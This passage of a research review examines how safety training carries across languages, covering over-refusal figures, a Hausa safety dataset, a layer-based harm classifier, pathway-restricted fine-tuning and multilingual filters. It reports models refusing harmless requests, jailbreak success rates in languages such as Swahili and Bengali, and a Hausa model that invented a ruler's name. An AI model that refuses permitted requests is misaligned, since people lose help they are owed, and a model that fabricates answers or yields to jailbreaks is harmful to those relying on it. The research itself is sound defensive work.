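Leaving out the general data isn't a solution, because it makes the model worse at following instructions. The original Apertus base model scored 67.8 on a test of following precise instructions after training on the full mixture, and 46.8 after training on the safety data alone.

Over-refusal depends on the model and the test. Supervised fine-tuning raised it in all three models. Preference training then brought it below the starting point in Apertus and close to it in Llama, but Olmo still refused a fifth of harmless requests. Many of these refusals were partial. When the researchers counted only outright refusals in a sample of replies from Apertus and Llama, most of the increase from supervised fine-tuning disappeared. A hedged answer is still worse than a full one, but the increase is less harmful than the table suggests.

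The same training raised Llama's refusal rate on OR-Bench, an English over-refusal test, from 4.6 to 24.8 percent and lowered Apertus's from 82.6 to 34.6 percent. Neuwinger and colleagues found that about a fifth of the requests in OR-Bench are harmful, so a perfect model would refuse roughly 20 percent of the test. The original Llama was therefore probably answering requests it should have declined.

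### Refusing in Hausa

At best, most languages will have much smaller datasets in the near future. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, built one for Hausa, which has more than 200 million speakers, mainly in Nigeria, Niger and Ghana. They machine-translated 10,000 English safety examples and had people correct 3,000 of them. The corrections included restoring harmful wording that the translation had softened and replacing Western organisations with local ones. They then trained Qwen 2.5 7B with supervised fine-tuning, followed by preference training, and had Google's Gemini judge its replies to 500 harmful and 200 harmless requests.

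| Version | Harmful requests judged safe | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness | Language quality of replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 9.6% | 25.6% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuned on the 3,000 corrected examples | 100% | 40.5% | 18.0% | 23.8% |
| Fine-tuned on all 10,000 | 100% | 24.5% | 26.0% | 35.0% |
| 3,000 examples, then preference training | 100% | 11.0% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
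| All 10,000, then preference training | 100% | 11.0% | 23.5% | 3.6% |

The first column of results is not a valid measure of safety. The original model scored 100 percent because its Hausa was too poor to give harmful answers, and the judge counted any reply without harmful content as safe, even an incoherent one. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, for example, the model produced a garbled description of the shop.

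Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to refuse requests in readable Hausa, at least sometimes, but did much less for ordinary answers. Even the best version was no more helpful than the original, and some of its fluent replies were wrong. When asked to name the ruler of Kano, it confidently made up a name. Refusals are probably easier to learn because they are all similar, while a good answer requires knowledge that a few thousand safety examples can't supply.

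Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model how to refuse and preference training teaches it when to refuse. The claim about preference training seems doubtful. After that stage, nearly every score returned to about where it had been before fine-tuning, and some of the published replies are almost identical to the original model's. Preference training may simply have undone the fine-tuning. In that case, false refusals fell because the model had gone back to writing bad Hausa, and it was no better at recognising harmful requests.

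In supervised fine-tuning, the 7,000 uncorrected translations cut false refusals from 40.5 to 24.5 percent. The team never compared equal amounts of corrected and uncorrected data, so this result doesn't show that quality is unimportant. The 2026 review by Lemofouet and colleagues reports that in Hindi, 40,000 filtered examples matched or beat 200,000 unfiltered ones. It also describes an attempt to copy refusals from an OpenAI model into open models in several languages. Without filtering, this made some models easier to jailbreak, by up to 16.6 percentage points, because they had learned from ambiguous refusals.

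### Training the parts that languages share

Collecting good safety data in hundreds of languages would be expensive. If a model already represents meaning similarly across languages, it may be cheaper to train it to refuse based on that shared representation. *LASA* describes a method for doing this with safety data in only English, Chinese and Korean.

The method begins by finding the layer where meaning matters most and language least. The researchers run the same requests through the model in several languages and calculate two silhouette scores at every layer. One measures how tightly each request groups with its own translations, and the other how tightly the requests group by language. They choose the layer

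*l*\* = argmax_l (*S*_meaning(*l*) − *S*_language(*l*))

which is the one where the first score exceeds the second by the most. In Llama 3.1 8B this is layer 14 of 32, and in Qwen 2.5 7B it is layer 19 of 28.

Next, they freeze the model and train a small classifier on the activations *h* at that layer. The classifier produces a number *z*, and σ(*z*) is its estimated probability that the request is harmful. Training minimises the usual loss for a yes-or-no question,

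*L* = −[*s* log σ(*z*) + (1 − *s*) log(1 − σ(*z*))]

where *s* is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one.

Finally, they train the model itself to take the classifier's verdict into account. For a request *x* and a reply *y*, they compare the model with a copy from before the training:

*r* = log [*P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) / *P*_ref(*y* | *x*, *z*)]

Training raises *r* for good replies and lowers it for bad ones. In practice, the classifier gives its verdict as a short note. If it detects harm, the model receives a sentence stating this before it starts its reply, and learns to refuse in the user's language.

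This last step uses an existing preference method called KTO, which learns from replies labelled individually as good or bad. The fairest comparison is therefore with KTO on its own, using the same three languages. These are the attack success rates in two languages that were not in the training data, averaged over two sets of requests:

| Model and language | Original | KTO alone | With the harm classifier |
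|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili | 52% | 22% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Bengali | 52% | 12% | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Swahili | 71% | 65% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Bengali | 39.5% | 19.5% | 10.5% |

The classifier helped most where ordinary training had failed. Training on English, Chinese and Korean examples taught Qwen almost nothing about refusing in Swahili, yet its middle layers evidently contained enough information to recognise harm in that language. In Bengali, Llama did about as well without the classifier as with it.

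The choice of layer also mattered. With the classifier on Llama's last layer, the average attack success rate over ten languages was 8.0 percent, which was worse than the 4.4 percent for KTO with no classifier. With the classifier on the chosen layer, the rate was 2.8 percent. The poor result at the last layer fits the evidence that late layers depend more on the language of the text.

General test scores stayed about the same or rose slightly. The main results don't include an over-refusal rate, which is a serious omission because every false alarm from the classifier becomes an explicit instruction to refuse. The method also has trouble with indirect requests. When requests were written partly in emoji whose meaning was hard to infer, attacks succeeded 11 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for one of the ordinary training methods.

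*Who Bridges Safety?* instead proposes finding the connections that produce refusals in English and training only those, without adding anything to the finished model.

The researchers score each neuron by how much it contributes to refusals of harmful requests. They keep the highest-scoring neurons, except those that also matter a lot for harmless requests. They then look for links between the remaining neurons in neighbouring layers. Two neurons count as linked if they tend to be active together on harmful requests and much less so on harmless ones, or if changing the first affects the second more than making the same change to a random neuron would. Together these links form what the paper calls a safety pathway. Each language has its own pathways, some of which overlap with the English ones.

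For the training data, the team takes harmful English requests with refusals and adds translations of both. The update at each step is

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η · (*m* ⊙ ∇*L*)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, η for the step size and ∇*L* for the adjustment that ordinary fine-tuning would make. The mask *m* has one entry per parameter, which is 1 if the parameter is on the English safety pathways and 0 otherwise. The symbol ⊙ means that the mask and the adjustment are multiplied entry by entry, so only the parameters on the pathways, between 0.46 and 0.71 percent of the total, can change.

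In Llama 3.1 8B, unsafe help in Swahili fell from 49 to 1 percent on one set of requests and from 38 to 6 percent on another. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge moved by less than half a point. To find out whether the pathways deserve the credit, the team used the same data to train other parts of the model. The table shows average attack success rates on the second set of requests:

| What the training could change | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
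|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 10.9% | 28.1% | 31.9% |
| Random pathways of the same size | 9.6% | 26.9% | 9.0% |
| All parameters | 8.7% | 24.5% | 8.9% |
| A small set of added parameters (LoRA) | 2.5% | 24.9% | 5.9% |
| The safety pathways | 2.5% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Training the selected pathways has a big advantage only in Qwen. In Llama, training random pathways achieved most of the improvement, so most of the gain must have come from the translated data. In Gemma, LoRA, a standard method that needs relatively little compute, did as well as training the selected pathways. Even the Qwen result needs some caution, because another table in the paper gives that model a starting rate of 15.2 percent instead of 28.1 percent.

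Unlike the classifier method, this one normally uses translated safety data in every target language, but it still helps when a language has none. The team left each of five languages out of Gemma's training data in turn and tested the model in the omitted language. The attack success rate averaged 3.9 percent, down from 10.1 percent. Bengali still had the highest rate of the five, at 7.3 percent, down from 13.0 percent.

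Some methods skip the training. The recalibration by Aziz and colleagues needed only 64 examples per language. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes others that edit a small set of weights, or copy the layers that matter for safety from a well-protected model into one specialised in a low-resource language. According to the review, these made attacks succeed less often, with little effect on general ability. All these methods require access to the model's weights, so only the developer can use them on a closed model.

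### Filters and translation

A filter is a separate model that reads the request, the reply or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. The main model is unchanged, so it loses no mathematical ability or fluency. But the filter adds computing time to every request, makes its own mistakes, and also has to work in the language being used. Llama Guard 3 prevented a much smaller share of violations in Thai than in English, and many of the filters that Azime and colleagues tested were little better than chance in African languages.

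Training a filter on the languages it will screen helps, as several examples in the same review show. SEALGuard, trained on 266,000 prompts in Southeast Asian languages, improved the rate of successful defence by 48 percent over Llama Guard. CultureGuard used 386,000 examples in nine languages, adapted to local cultures and checked by native speakers, and beat filters trained on translated English data. LionGuard 2, a filter for Singapore, outperformed commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks, and its developers found that adding directly translated training data made it worse.

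Those datasets are large, and most low-resource languages have nothing comparable. ConsistentGuard, a filter that reasons before giving a verdict, reportedly outperformed larger filters after training on only 1,000 examples. But reasoning slows each check, and a filter has to run on everything.

The alternative to a multilingual classifier is to translate the text into English and use an English filter. Bell and colleagues compared the two approaches for toxic text in 2025 and reported that translating first worked better in most low-resource languages. This would make sense if the translation systems were trained on more text in those languages than the classifier was.

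With a stronger classifier, the advantage of translation seems to disappear. To check its judge, *LASA* compared GPT-4o's verdicts on 200 replies in ten languages with human labels. GPT-4o was right 96.5 percent of the time when it read the original replies and 95.5 percent when it read English translations. In Swahili, the hardest of the ten, the figures were 80 percent and 75 percent. These differences amount to only one or two replies, so translation seems to have made no difference.

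Translation can also hide harm by turning a slur or the name of a local extremist group into something neutral. The people correcting the Hausa data found that machine translation tended to soften harmful language. Translation into English could do the same, and the problem would be worst for the local harms that English filters already cover least.

A developer could go further and have the main model work in English, translating the request into English and the reply back. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* tested this on harmless tasks. In the low-resource languages, translation produced better replies from the 8B models than asking them to answer directly, even with Meta's original chat version. It did not improve the 70B models' replies. The experiment measured only reply quality, but a small model working in English could presumably also rely on its English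 refusals.

### More pretraining text

The most basic fix would be to train the model on more text in the language before safety training. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether this makes refusals more reliable. In the closest attempt, the ALMA experiment by Shen and colleagues, extra multilingual pretraining left the gap unchanged.

*LASA* offers some indirect evidence. The researchers compared Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes and found that the harm classifier recognised harmful Swahili requests better in models with higher Swahili exam scores. The relationship followed a curve that rises and then levels off:

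accuracy = *c* · (1 − *a*·e^(−*b*·*M*))

*M* is the model's score on a Swahili version of MMLU, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted constants. The curve fits closely (*R*² = 0.988), but the Qwen 2.5 series has few models, and a curve with three fitted constants can easily match a handful of points. Larger models are also generally better, so the curve may not reflect an effect of language ability. If it does, more text would help most in languages that a model barely understands, and would stop helping once the model understands them reasonably well.

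However, a model may recognise harm and still not refuse. If a model is harmless mainly because it writes a language badly, like the one in the Hausa study, training it on more text in that language could make it more dangerous. Upadhayay and Behzadan found in 2025 that adapting a model to a new language can also weaken its earlier safety training, even when all the new data is harmless.

Adding text is also the most expensive way to narrow the gap. Under the scaling law from Longpre and colleagues, doubling the number of languages without making the model worse at the existing ones takes nearly twice the training compute. For many languages, the text doesn't exist. A developer who adds a language will also have to repeat the safety training and testing afterwards, and the model's replies in that language must be good enough to show whether it is refusing or just failing to answer.
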